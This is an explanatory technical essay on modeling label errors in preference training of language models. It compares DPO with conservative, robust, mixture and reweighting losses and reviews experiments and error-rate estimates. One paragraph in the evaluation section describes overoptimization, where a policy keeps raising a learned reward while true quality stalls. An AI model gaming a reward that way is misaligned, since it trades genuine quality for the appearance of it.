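# Does modeling errors in preference labels produce better aligned language models?

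## Preference labels, their errors, and how aligned models are judged

In preference training, a language model learns from comparisons between answers. A person or another model reads two answers to the same prompt and labels the better one. Developers gather thousands of these labels and adjust the model until it tends to produce the kind of answer labeled better. Many of the labels are wrong, or would differ if someone else made them. Since 2023, researchers have proposed training objectives that account for this, called noise-aware losses, and most of the papers proposing them report better models. Other researchers doubt the gain. Some argue that carefully tuned ordinary training does as well, and others that developers should put the effort into cleaning the data instead.

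### From a marked pair to a trained model

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer need not be correct; it only has to be preferred to the rejected one.

The older route from pairs to a finished model has two steps, which follow a first round of fine-tuning on example answers. Developers first train a reward model, usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single score r(x, y) for an answer. To learn scores from choices they need a rule that connects the two, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

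P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give one half, and a gap of 2.2 gives about 90%. Training minimizes the dataset average of −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), which pushes the chosen answer's score above the rejected one's.

The second step is reinforcement learning. The language model in training, called the policy and written π, produces answers; the reward model scores them; and the updates shift probability toward answers that score well. Left alone this process drifts into text that the reward model scores highly and nobody wants, so developers subtract a penalty and maximize

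average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the reference model, normally the policy before preference training. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from π₀'s. The parameter β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the separate reward model. They started from the fact that the penalized objective has an exact solution: the best policy takes each answer's probability under the reference model, multiplies it by e^(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives

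r(x, y) = β · log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ] + a term that depends only on the prompt

Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the last term cancels. What remains is a loss in the policy alone, the DPO loss:

L = −log σ( β · log[ π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ] − β · log[ π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ] )

The policy now doubles as a reward model, with β times the log-ratio as its implicit reward. For the policy to assign 90% probability to a label, the quantity inside σ has to reach 2.2, which requires a difference of 22 between the two log-ratios at β = 0.1 and 4.4 at β = 0.5. A larger β therefore lets the policy fit the same labels while staying closer to the reference model. However, β does not set a stopping point, because the loss on a pair with a single label keeps falling as the gap widens.

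The gradient of this loss shows why a wrong label might be especially harmful. Each pair's update has a weight equal to the probability that the current policy assigns to the opposite label. If the policy has correctly learned to put 95% on the better answer, a correct label on that pair gets a weight of 0.05 and a reversed label gets 0.95, nineteen times as much. A reversed label's weight therefore grows as the policy improves. The same weighting is useful when the policy is wrong and the label is right, and Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without it could make the model degenerate. But the formula can't distinguish a wrong label from a wrong policy, so it gives both cases a large weight.

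### Three ways for a label to go wrong

Label noise means labels that differ from the judgment the training is meant to capture. The phrase covers at least three different situations.

The simplest kind of label error is a slip. For example, one answer dates the fall of the Bastille to 1789 and another to 1798, and a tired annotator clicks on the second by mistake. A true label exists in this case, and the annotator would agree with it on a second look.

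In a near-tie, by contrast, the annotator picks more or less at random, as when two summaries of one post differ by an adjective and the form has no option for "equal". The sensible target for such a pair is a probability close to one half, even if one summary is arguably slightly better.

Annotators can also disagree without either making a mistake. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the prompt "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" with one answer of 356 words and another of 53. Someone who wants the considerations laid out prefers the first, and someone who wants a quick reply prefers the second. Each person has a true label, but the pair has none until somebody decides whose judgment counts, and a majority vote may favor different answers in different groups of annotators.

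The Bradley-Terry model accounts for near-ties, but not for slips or disagreement. When two answers have close scores, it predicts that the weaker one will win almost half the time. Slips also occur on pairs with a very large score gap, where the model puts the chance of an upset near zero. A flip rate, written ε, accounts for slips by adding an assumed probability that a label is reversed, whatever the gap. It does not account for disagreement. A population split evenly between two strong tastes produces the same labels as a population of indifferent people choosing at random, and a single score gap cannot represent the difference.

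Standard practice still treats all three as noise. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the assumption behind this, which is that each label is a noisy sample of one stable preference, so enough labels, suitably averaged, will recover it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats label noise and preference ambiguity as separate problems. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, separates random variation from systematic variation, which has structure a model could learn. Modeling label errors with a single flip rate treats both kinds of variation as random.

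How the three divide up in real data is only partly known. Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual votes behind two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and sorted the causes of disagreements by hand. Differences over length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, unclear prompts in 20% and 22%, and factual or other errors in the answers in 14% and 24%; a case could have several causes. They conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste. The samples were small, and the three authors who cross-checked the categories agreed only moderately. Readers who look for a sensible reason behind a disagreement also tend to find one, so the exercise probably undercounts slips. Still, the examples suggest that most disagreements are not misclicks.

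When training ignored the distinction, their reward models, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, produced score gaps on disputed pairs much like those on pairs where annotators agreed. This happened even when the training data included every individual vote.

People are not fully consistent with themselves either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined cases where the same annotator had scored answers to similar prompts. The median annotator's scores differed by at least 15 points in more than half of these cases in PRISM, a dataset of human ratings of chatbots, and in about a third of them in PluriHarms, another dataset. Some of these gaps may be deliberate, since the prompts were similar but not identical.

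### How many labels are wrong

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) put the share of noisy pairs at 20–40%, based on rates from earlier work that they collected in a table. The table is useful as history, but its rows measure different things. The first four rows below come from that table, and the rest are more recent.

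| Data | What disagreed with what | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, chatbot answers | one human and another | 19% without ties, 37% with | Gao and colleagues |
| TL;DR, summaries of Reddit posts | AI labeler or reward model and human label | 21–27% | Gao and colleagues |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | AI labeler and human label | about 30% | Gao and colleagues |
| Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) | reward model and human label | 26% | Gao and colleagues |
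| MultiPref | any of four annotators | 39% of pairs | Zhang and colleagues |
| HelpSteer2 | any of three to five annotators | 24% of pairs | Zhang and colleagues |

The 19–37% in the first row comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), in which two human judges agreed on 81% of questions with ties excluded and 63% with ties included. Gao and colleagues describe the disagreement as the share of crowd workers' labels that are noisy. But the judges were 58 people, mostly graduate students, and neither judge's verdict was a ground truth. The 37% figure also includes ties, which make disagreement easier, since two judges choosing at random among three verdicts would agree only a third of the time. *Style Over Substance* (2023) attributes a similar gap in agreement between language models and humans, 80% versus 60%, to whether ties are included.

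Even when disagreement comes from slips, the disagreement rate is higher than the flip rate. If two annotators each err independently with probability ε, they disagree with probability 2ε(1 − ε), so 19% disagreement implies that each is wrong about 11% of the time. The gap is larger with four annotators. If each errs 10% of the time, they would split on about a third of all pairs, not far from the 39% in MultiPref. A paper that uses a published disagreement rate as ε may be assuming about twice as much error as there is.

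The rows for AI labelers and reward models instead use the human label as the reference. They count how often a model disagreed with it, which mixes the human's errors with the model's.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains the widest comparison so far. Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab, a tool that flags examples whose label conflicts with a trained model's predictions, on five public datasets. It flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 39% in Anthropic's HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP. Nobody confirmed that the flagged labels were errors, so the spread may be more informative than any one number. The SHP figure is especially hard to accept as an error rate. If 48% of two-way labels were wrong, they would be nearly random, yet the reward model in the older table reproduced 74% of the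 SHP labels. Part of the explanation may be that Pan and colleagues score answers one at a time, so a good answer that lost to an excellent one can look mislabeled.

All of these figures estimate error by disagreement with a reference, which may be another person, a panel or a model. They overcount errors when the reference is wrong or no true label exists, and undercount them when everyone makes the same mistake. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a fluent wrong answer that annotators prefer to a clumsy right one. If all the annotators choose the wrong answer, their labels agree perfectly and the error isn't counted.

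The data have also changed since the older measurements. According to Lambert, most of the popular datasets for DPO and similar methods now take their labels from a strong model's ratings. In the data for two recent open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the chosen answers came from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter model of the same family. A label in such a dataset is wrong when the small model gave the better answer, and human disagreement rates are of little help in estimating how often that happens.

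### What the usual scores measure

Papers in this field rely mostly on win rate, the share of test prompts on which a judge prefers a model's answer to a comparison answer. The judge may be a person, a strong language model or a reward model that the experimenter treats as the truth. Win rate doesn't measure how much better the answers are, and it means little unless the reader knows what the model was compared with. A model can beat its own starting point on 70% of prompts and still lose to a rival on 80%.

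Language models used as judges are also biased. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* reports that when the experimenters swapped the order of deliberately similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict on 65% of pairs and Claude-v1 on 24%. In 21 of 23 cases, Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred an answer after it was padded with a reworded copy of its own list, while GPT-4 did so in 2. Those models are long out of date, but newer judges could still distort evaluations of noise-aware training. If one family of models both labels the training pairs and judges the results, a shared preference for longer answers raises the win rate of whichever loss best fits that preference. Zhang and colleagues add that model judges still pick a winner when people disagree, which penalizes a model that asks what an ambiguous prompt means.

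Preference accuracy is the share of held-out pairs that a reward model, or a policy through its implicit reward, ranks in the same order as the label. Measuring it takes little compute and needs no judge. But the held-out labels also contain errors, and the pairs usually come from other models, so a good score may not carry over to the policy's own answers. Lambert describes how DPO training often lowers the probability of both answers but lowers that of the rejected one more, so accuracy improves even though the chosen answer becomes less likely.

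Overoptimization occurs when a policy keeps gaining on a learned reward while its true quality stalls or falls. It differs from overfitting, in which a model does worse on new examples of the same task, because the policy does get better at earning the reward, but the reward is an imperfect measure of quality. Lambert describes a 2022 Anthropic experiment that split a preference dataset in half and trained a reward model on each half. A policy optimized against the first reward model initially improved on both, but after about 150,000 training samples, its gains on the first stopped carrying over to the second. This method detects errors peculiar to one half of the data. A bias present in both halves would raise both scores and go unnoticed. Detecting it requires a measure of quality that isn't derived from the same labels, which few experiments have.

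### Three claims that need separate evidence

When a paper reports that its loss is robust to noise, it may be asserting any of three things.

The first claim is that the loss resists added errors. To test it, the experimenter reverses a known share of the labels and checks whether performance falls less with the new loss than with the standard one. Gao and colleagues measured the damage that such a loss would have to prevent. They treated the preferences of an 11-billion-parameter reward model as correct, added errors to them, and used DPO to train a 770-million-parameter model on the resulting labels. Up to 30% noise, each additional 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points; beyond 40%, each lowered it by 20 to 30. Training still helped at 45%. It made little difference whether the errors were uniform flips, near-ties decided by chance or the result of inaccurate scoring.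 The experiment could not include real disagreement, because a single reward model defined the right answer to every pair. That model had learned from human labels, so any mistakes it had absorbed counted as correct.

The second claim is that the loss improves a model trained on labels as collected, with no errors added. Developers care more about this claim, and the first does not establish it. Artificial flips are usually uniform and occur at a known rate, which suits a correction that assumes a single error rate ε. Collected labels probably contain fewer mistakes than the published disagreement rates suggest, since some disagreement reflects differences in taste, and their error rate is unknown.

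The third claim is that the loss beats a well-tuned baseline at scale. A new loss can win on labels as collected because researchers tuned its settings but left DPO's β, learning rate and training length at their defaults. The gain may also be real in a small model but vanish in a large one. In a related case, Llama 2's developers at Meta changed the reward-model loss to account for how strongly annotators preferred one answer, which is information about near-ties. Lambert reports that the Llama 3 team removed the term after seeing diminishing improvements with scale.

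## The case for correcting the loss for a known error rate

Suppose 90% of careful readers would prefer answer A to answer B, but mistakes reverse one label in five. A's share of the recorded labels then falls to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%. DPO fits the recorded labels, so with enough of them the scaled margin m, the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss, settles near 1.05, which corresponds to 74%, rather than the 2.2 that corresponds to 90%. Collecting more labels doesn't help, because the new ones have the same error rate. A trainer who knows that rate can correct the loss for it and recover the 90%.

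DPO still ranks A above B in this example, because random flips at a rate below one half shrink the winning answer's majority of labels without changing which answer wins. Retuning β would not undo the damage, because the shrinkage is uneven. At ε = 0.2, a 60% preference keeps about three fifths of its margin, while a 99% preference keeps less than a third, since no answer can expect to win more than 80% of the recorded labels. DPO therefore mostly loses the difference between a clear improvement and a slight one.

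### The mixture likelihood

The most direct remedy is to write the flips into the predicted probability of each label:

P = (1 − ε) · σ(m) + ε · σ(−m)

An answer can be marked as chosen either because the annotator preferred it or because the annotator preferred the other answer and a slip reversed the label. Training minimizes −log P, where P is the label's total probability across both cases. Because P never falls below the error rate ε, the loss on a single label is at most −log ε, which is 1.6 at ε = 0.2, whereas the DPO loss on a label that contradicts the policy grows without limit. *Label Noise* (2023), a paper on classifiers, describes this strategy as forward correction, in which the trainer adds noise to the model's predictions before comparing them with noisy data.

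Correcting for a known error rate is an older idea than preference-trained chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players from people's choices between video clips one to two seconds long. Their reward model included a 10% chance that the person had answered uniformly at random, which amounts to a flip rate of 5% because half of all random answers pick the better clip. They reasoned that people err at a constant rate, which doesn't fall to zero even when one clip is far better. That rate accounts for slips, and annotators could handle near-ties by marking two clips as equally good.

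The paper by Christiano and colleagues is a precedent for this assumption, but it doesn't show whether the error term helped. They tested six changes to their algorithm, such as training one reward model instead of several, but did not test removing the error term.

*B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, later built the same assumption into simulated teachers that flip their answers with probability ε. But it also simulates other human failings, with some teachers choosing partly at random and others giving too much weight to the end of a clip.

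### Conservative and robust DPO

Two other losses start from the same flip rate. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, trace conservative DPO, or cDPO, to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors. It takes the logarithm of each term before averaging:

cDPO loss = −(1 − ε) · log σ(m) − ε · log σ(−m)

Jensen's inequality says that the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. The cDPO loss is therefore never smaller than the mixture loss, and minimizing it lowers an upper bound on the mixture loss. The cDPO loss is also a case of label smoothing, an old technique from classification. The developer trains the policy toward a probability of 1 − ε that the chosen answer wins, rather than toward certainty. If annotators err one time in five, the target is 80%, which is a sensible degree of confidence in any single label.

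Chowdhury and colleagues object that the mixture and cDPO are both biased: averaged over the random flips, neither loss equals the DPO loss on the true labels. They wanted a loss that does, and derived robust DPO, or rDPO. With L(m) = −log σ(m) for the ordinary DPO loss, it is

rDPO loss = [ (1 − ε) · L(m) − ε · L(−m) ] / (1 − 2ε)

The proof is short. Let L⁺ be the DPO loss under the true label of a pair and L⁻ the loss under the reversed one. With probability 1 − ε the recorded label is true, and the numerator is (1 − ε)L⁺ − εL⁻. With probability ε it is reversed, and the numerator is (1 − ε)L⁻ − εL⁺. Averaging the two gives

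[(1 − ε)² − ε²] · L⁺ + [ε(1 − ε) − ε(1 − ε)] · L⁻

The second bracket is zero and the first equals 1 − 2ε, which the denominator cancels. Only L⁺ remains.

If the error rate ε is 0.2 and a policy gives the better answer a scaled margin of 1, the DPO loss on the true label is 0.31. The rDPO loss is −0.02 if the recorded label is true and 1.65 if it is reversed, and the average of these, weighted 0.8 and 0.2, is also 0.31. The correction increases variance, so a single label gives a much rougher estimate than a clean one would. Under the bound that Chowdhury and colleagues derive, the data requirement rises steeply as ε nears one half. The method comes from classification, where *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) calls it backward correction and notes that the corrected loss can be negative.

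Bias is a much more serious objection to cDPO than to the mixture loss. In the example with 74% of recorded labels for A, the mixture loss is lowest when P is 74%, which requires σ(m) to be the correct 90%. Its value differs from that of the clean loss, but both are lowest at the same σ(m). Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) prove this in general in *When Human Preferences Flip*, provided that the flip rate is correct. cDPO in effect flips the labels a second time, since they already contain the flips. It mixes 74% and 26% in the proportions 0.8 and 0.2 and so trains the policy toward 64%, which is further from the truth than the 74% that uncorrected DPO trains toward.

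The calculation assumes that many labels bear on the same comparison, so that the policy fits their average. If the policy instead memorizes a single label for a pair, DPO will push it toward certainty, and cDPO's target of 80% is better.

### One label, four gradients

The function L has a convenient property: L(−m) = L(m) + m. Substituting it into the two formulas gives

cDPO loss = L(m) + ε · m

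rDPO loss = L(m) − [ε / (1 − 2ε)] · m

cDPO adds a term to the DPO loss that penalizes a larger margin, while rDPO adds one that rewards it. At ε = 0.2, cDPO replaces the label targets 1 and 0 with 0.8 and 0.2, and rDPO replaces them with 1.33 and −0.33, which are not probabilities.

The gradients show the same opposition. Each loss updates the policy in the direction that raises the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, multiplied by a weight. For DPO the weight is 1 − σ(m), the probability that the policy assigns to the opposite label. cDPO subtracts ε from that weight, and rDPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε). The mixture multiplies it by (1 − 2ε)σ(m)/P, as Xu and colleagues derive. The table applies these formulas to a pair with one truly better answer, which the policy already favors by a scaled margin of 1. The last column averages over the 80% of cases in which the label is correct and the 20%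 in which it is reversed and the update goes in the wrong direction.

| Loss (ε = 0.2) | Weight if the label is correct | Weight if the label is reversed | Average push toward the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| cDPO | 0.07 | 0.53 | −0.05 |
| rDPO | 0.60 | 1.06 | 0.27 |
| Mixture | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.08 |

With clean labels, DPO would push with a weight of 0.27. rDPO matches that weight on average, as proved, by pushing harder on every label. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that rDPO therefore moves the policy in the wrong direction more aggressively than DPO does on a flipped pair, and that it relies on most labels being correct. At this margin, cDPO is already pulling the policy back, because the average target it derives from these labels is 68% and the policy is at 73%.

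The losses also differ in when they stop pushing the margin up. On a single label that agrees with the policy, the cDPO weight reaches zero when σ(m) = 1 − ε, a margin of 1.4 at ε = 0.2, and turns negative beyond it. The DPO weight approaches zero but never reaches it. The rDPO weight never drops below ε/(1 − 2ε), here one third, and the loss falls toward minus infinity as the margin grows. This is harmless when the data contain many similar pairs, because the effects of correct and reversed labels balance at the right margin. But most preference pairs carry a single label, and a large enough model can memorize each one separately, in which case no opposing label keeps the margin from growing.

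Work on classifiers suggests that the danger is real. *SIGUA* (2018) reports that flexible networks drive the backward-corrected loss below zero and overfit. *Label Noise* adds that noisy labels imply a minimum loss for any predictor that doesn't fit the noise, and proposes keeping the training loss from falling below it. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (Liu, 2021) proves a related result for models that memorize their training labels. Loss correction very probably beats memorizing the noisy labels on examples with many near-copies in the data, but there is a real chance that it does worse on rare examples. Whether a preference pair counts as rare depends on how much it shares with other pairs, which surely differs between "write a positive review" and an obscure legal question.

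*To Smooth or Not?* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studies the general choice between ordinary smoothing and its reverse. It places both on one scale, on which the formula for rDPO is a negative amount of smoothing. In its experiments, mostly on small tabular datasets and images, positive smoothing did better when few labels were wrong, and negative smoothing did better when many were. The paper's explanation is that label noise already smooths the data. If a model trained on clean labels does best with targets of 90% and 10%, then a flip rate of 10% already supplies the right amount of smoothing, and above that rate the trainer should use negative smoothing to remove the excess.

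Calling both losses "robust to noise" therefore hides a disagreement, and TRL, an open-source library for training language models, has made it easier to miss. An older version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* uses the same setting, called label smoothing, for the assumed noise in both cDPO and rDPO. Raising it softens training under cDPO but sharpens it under rDPO. The current page, Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, still uses that name for the flip probability in rDPO, although the loss does the opposite of smoothing.

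### The movie-review experiments

Chowdhury and colleagues tested rDPO on writing positive continuations of film reviews, a task with known correct preferences. They took the first 20 tokens of IMDb reviews, generated four continuations of each with a GPT-2 large model, and scored them with a sentiment classifier that served as the true reward. Each set of four continuations makes six pairs, and they kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1. This left 10,000 pairs for training and 2,000 for evaluation. They then flipped each training label with probability 0.4 and trained for 1,000 steps with 16 pairs per step.

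In a parallel experiment, they trained a separate reward model with the standard, conservative or robust version of the loss, then used it to train the policy with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The table gives the mean reward of the final policies.

| Method | Standard loss, clean labels | Standard loss, 40% flipped | Conservative loss, 40% flipped | Robust loss, 40% flipped |
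|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Reward model and PPO | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

With DPO, the robust loss recovered all the performance lost to the flipped labels. Two other alternatives to DPO, SLiC and IPO, which replace its logarithmic loss with a hinge and a square, scored 0.90 and 0.82. The standard deviations, 0.32 for DPO and 0.37 for cDPO, are almost exactly what they would be if every review scored either 0 or 1, so the means can be read roughly as success rates. About one in eight DPO reviews were not positive, compared with about one in six for cDPO and hardly any for rDPO.

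cDPO scores low because at ε = 0.4 its average target is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%, which trains the policy to have almost no preference between the answers. rDPO gives every label a weight between 2 and 3, whatever the policy predicts, so it comes close to counting each label as one vote. With thousands of pairs that all depend on the same property, a 60% majority is easily enough to determine the preference.

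This is fair evidence that the correction works as proved, but the conditions could hardly have been better for rDPO. The experimenters set the flip rate themselves, so they knew it, and they flipped labels without regard to content. The true labels always favored the higher score, so no margin could be too large. The classifier that produced the labels also produced the evaluation scores, and the tables report only those scores, not how far each policy moved from the reference model. DPO's score also varied during training. It was 0.93 after 200 steps, 0.72 after 400 and 0.88 from step 600 on, so stopping at 200 steps would have removed almost half of its deficit.

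Chowdhury and colleagues describe the PPO results as similar, but there the conservative loss beats the standard one, 0.87 to 0.78, after losing to it under DPO. The reason may be that PPO can work well with a reward model that ranks answers correctly even if the gaps between its scores are too small, while in DPO those gaps directly determine the policy. The reversal could also be chance, since the reported spreads measure variation between reviews, not between training runs. Either way, a loss that helps a reward model may not help DPO. The paper also reports gains for rDPO on dialogue data with no added label flips, where the true error rate was unknown.

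### If the error rate is wrong

The proof requires the correct error rate ε, but *ROPO* (2024), a paper on a different noise-aware loss, notes that published estimates range from 20% to 40%. Chowdhury and colleagues assume a known rate in their theory but tune it in practice. On the dialogue data they tried four values from 0.1 to 0.4, and 0.1 gave the highest accuracy on held-out pairs. The held-out labels also contain errors, but these need not affect the choice, because uniform flips pull every model's measured accuracy toward one half without changing which model is ahead.

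Setting ε too high is the more dangerous error. Given enough data, rDPO trains the policy toward a probability of

(recorded share − assumed ε) / (1 − 2 · assumed ε)

The 19% disagreement between MT-Bench's human judges, for example, points to an error rate of about 11%. At that rate, a pair that 90% of people would judge one way has a recorded share of about 81%. If a developer sets ε to 19% instead, the formula gives 0.622/0.62 for this pair, slightly more than 1. No finite margin yields a probability above 1, so training keeps pushing the two answers apart for as long as it runs. The mixture has the same defect in principle, but its gradient fades as the margin grows.

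An estimate that is too low does less harm. If the true rate is 20% and the developer assumes 10%, the same 90% preference comes out at 80%, which is closer to the truth than the 74% under DPO. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* suggests hedging this way by blending the estimated error rates with the assumption of no errors before correcting.

Near-ties create the same problem as an inflated ε. If most of the "wrong" labels in a dataset are on pairs of almost equal quality, the Bradley-Terry model already accounts for them, and clear-cut pairs have hardly any errors. A uniform correction will then exaggerate the clear-cut pairs' margins, which were already right.

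### If some pairs attract more errors than others

Few people would claim that annotators actually make errors at a uniform rate. *RE-PO*, which also proposes a noise-aware method, disputes the premise that all labels are equally reliable, citing inconsistent instructions, uneven expertise and careless or hostile annotators. Xu and colleagues argue that it makes no sense to assume the chance of an error is unrelated to what the annotator is reading. Long answers, for example, are more tiring to compare.

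Xu and colleagues tested what happens when this premise fails. They used a small statistical model to give each pair a flip probability based on features such as length, and reversed the label wherever that probability passed 0.8. They had trained the model so that a chosen share of the pairs would pass this threshold. Two pairs with the same features were therefore either both flipped or both left unchanged, and some kinds of pair had only wrong labels. The table shows win rates against the model before preference training, with 20% of labels flipped. Language models judged responses to 1,000 prompts in each case, so differences of two or three points mean little. FA-DPO is Xu and colleagues' own method, which uses the mixture loss with a separate ε for each pair.

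| Model and data | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, UltraFeedback | 56.4% | 66.1% | 54.9% | 66.9% |
| Pythia 1B, HH Golden | 30.0% | 62.3% | 53.6% | 82.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | 62.9% | 64.5% | 59.8% | 65.1% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 45.8% | 47.8% | 44.8% | 61.4% |

rDPO does no better than DPO in three of the four rows, and cDPO is ahead of it in all of them, the reverse of the movie-review result. This makes sense given how each loss works. Where errors cluster, reversed labels can be the majority among similar pairs, and rDPO amplifies whatever the majority says. With 40% of labels flipped, the Pythia model trained with rDPO on UltraFeedback ranked only 47.7% of clean test pairs correctly, worse than a coin toss. A loss that holds the policy back at least limits the damage. The figures are erratic, though. On the same data DPO's win rate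 rose from 56% to 65% when the share of flipped labels went from 20% to 30%, which no theory of label noise would predict.

FA-DPO estimates the flip probability ε for each pair with a logistic regression, trained in alternation with the policy. If the estimate exceeds one half, the weight changes sign, and the policy learns the opposite of the recorded label. FA-DPO did best in every row of the table, but the conditions were favorable. Xu and colleagues restricted it to length features to imitate an imperfect noise model, yet length was one of the features that generated the flips, and FA-DPO's estimates correlated with the actual flip probabilities at 0.94.

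The flip rate is harder to estimate on real data. A recorded share of 74% is equally consistent with a 90% preference and a 20% flip rate or a 74% preference and no flips. If the flip rate can vary between pairs, labels alone aren't enough to distinguish these cases, so the estimate depends on an assumption about what errors look like. Xu and colleagues' convergence proof for the flip model avoids this difficulty by assuming that the policy already predicts the true preferences. Their use of length as a sign of error is also open to dispute. Zhang and colleagues also found that length was a common cause of disagreement, but they attributed most disagreement to taste. A flip model that learns to give less weight to labels on long answers may be correcting tired annotators' mistakes or overriding the preferences of people who wanted the longer answer.

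## The case for giving suspect pairs less weight

Other methods allow for uneven error rates without estimating flip rates. During training, most of them compute how probable each recorded label is under the current policy and give improbable labels less weight.

Giving suspect pairs less weight can work because neural networks usually learn shared patterns before they memorize exceptions. Suppose that 1,000 pairs each set a polite answer against a rude one, and that 200 of the labels are reversed by mistake. The policy can lower its loss on the other 800 pairs at once by learning to prefer polite answers, but it has to memorize the reversed labels one by one. For part of training, the reversed labels therefore have a much higher loss than the others. DPO gives them the most weight at this stage, when reducing their weight would help most.

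### Dr. DPO

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, proposed distributionally robustifying DPO, or Dr. DPO. Let h stand for log σ(m), the logarithm of the probability that the policy assigns to the recorded label. The DPO loss on a pair is −h, and DPO counts every pair equally. Dr. DPO instead uses whichever pair weights make the weighted average of h highest, with a limit on the KL divergence between those weights and equal ones. This problem has an exact solution, so the method needs only one extra line of code. The loss is

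L = −β' · log( average of e^(h/β') )

and its gradient is the DPO gradient with each pair multiplied by

w = e^(h/β') / average of e^(h/β')

The new setting β' is separate from DPO's β and controls how strongly the weights depend on h. When β' is very large, every weight is close to 1 and the method becomes DPO. When β' is small, nearly all the weight goes to labels that are already probable under the policy.

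Wu and colleagues illustrate this with two pairs, one with h = −0.1 and the other, which has a flipped label, with h = −1.0. The policy therefore gives the recorded labels probabilities of 90% and 37%. At β' = 0.1, the exponentials are 0.368 and 0.00005. Dividing each by their average, 0.184, gives weights of about 2.0 and 0.0, so training practically ignores the flipped pair. At β' = 1, the recommended default, the exponentials are 0.905 and 0.368, and the weights are 1.42 and 0.58.

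The default discount is milder than it looks from those last two numbers, because it multiplies a DPO weight that already favors the flipped pair. DPO gives the correct pair a weight of 0.10 and the flipped pair 0.63. After the multiplication, the weights are 0.14 and 0.37, so the flipped pair still has 2.7 times as much influence as the correct one, down from 6.6 times under DPO.

The method's name is somewhat misleading. Distributionally robust optimization normally means training against the least favorable weighting of the data. Here, that would give more weight to the pairs with the highest loss, and so to the flipped ones. Wu and colleagues' weighting instead maximizes the likelihood of the labels, so it is the most favorable case, although they describe it as a worst case. This is a sensible way to handle wrong labels, but it loses the usual guarantee of acceptable performance under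 the worst weighting.

At the first training step, the policy equals the reference model, so every margin is zero and every weight is 1. Pairs are discounted only as the policy learns to tell answers apart. This delay probably helps. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a related form of reweighting and finds that, when every label is equally likely to be flipped, discounting pairs near the start of training removes more correct signal than noise. Discounting begins to help once the average probability that the policy gives to the wrong answer falls below the flip rate.

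### ROPO's loss and its filter

ROPO, short for robust preference optimization, combines a discount with outright removal. Its loss, as *ROPO* defines it, is

L = c · [ −log σ(m) + α · σ(−m) ], where c = 4α / (1 + α)²

The first term in the brackets is the DPO loss. The second is the probability that the policy assigns to the opposite label, multiplied by α, which is 14 in the main experiments. A probability can't exceed 1, so a single wrong label can add at most α to this term. The constant c scales the loss so that no pair's gradient weight exceeds 1.

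ROPO's second term has almost the same effect as Dr. DPO at its default setting. When β' = 1, e^(h/β') is σ(m), so Dr. DPO minimizes the negative logarithm of the average probability of the recorded labels. ROPO's second term is one minus that average, so both are lowest when the average probability is highest. The table shows the resulting gradient weights, relative to a pair on which the policy is undecided.

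| Probability of the recorded label under the policy | 95% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1 | 1.50 | 1.90 |
| Dr. DPO (β' = 1) | 0.19 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| ROPO (α = 14) | 0.18 | 0.72 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.40 |

The weights in Dr. DPO and ROPO peak near 50% and then fall, unlike DPO's weight. ROPO's weight levels off above zero because of its DPO term.

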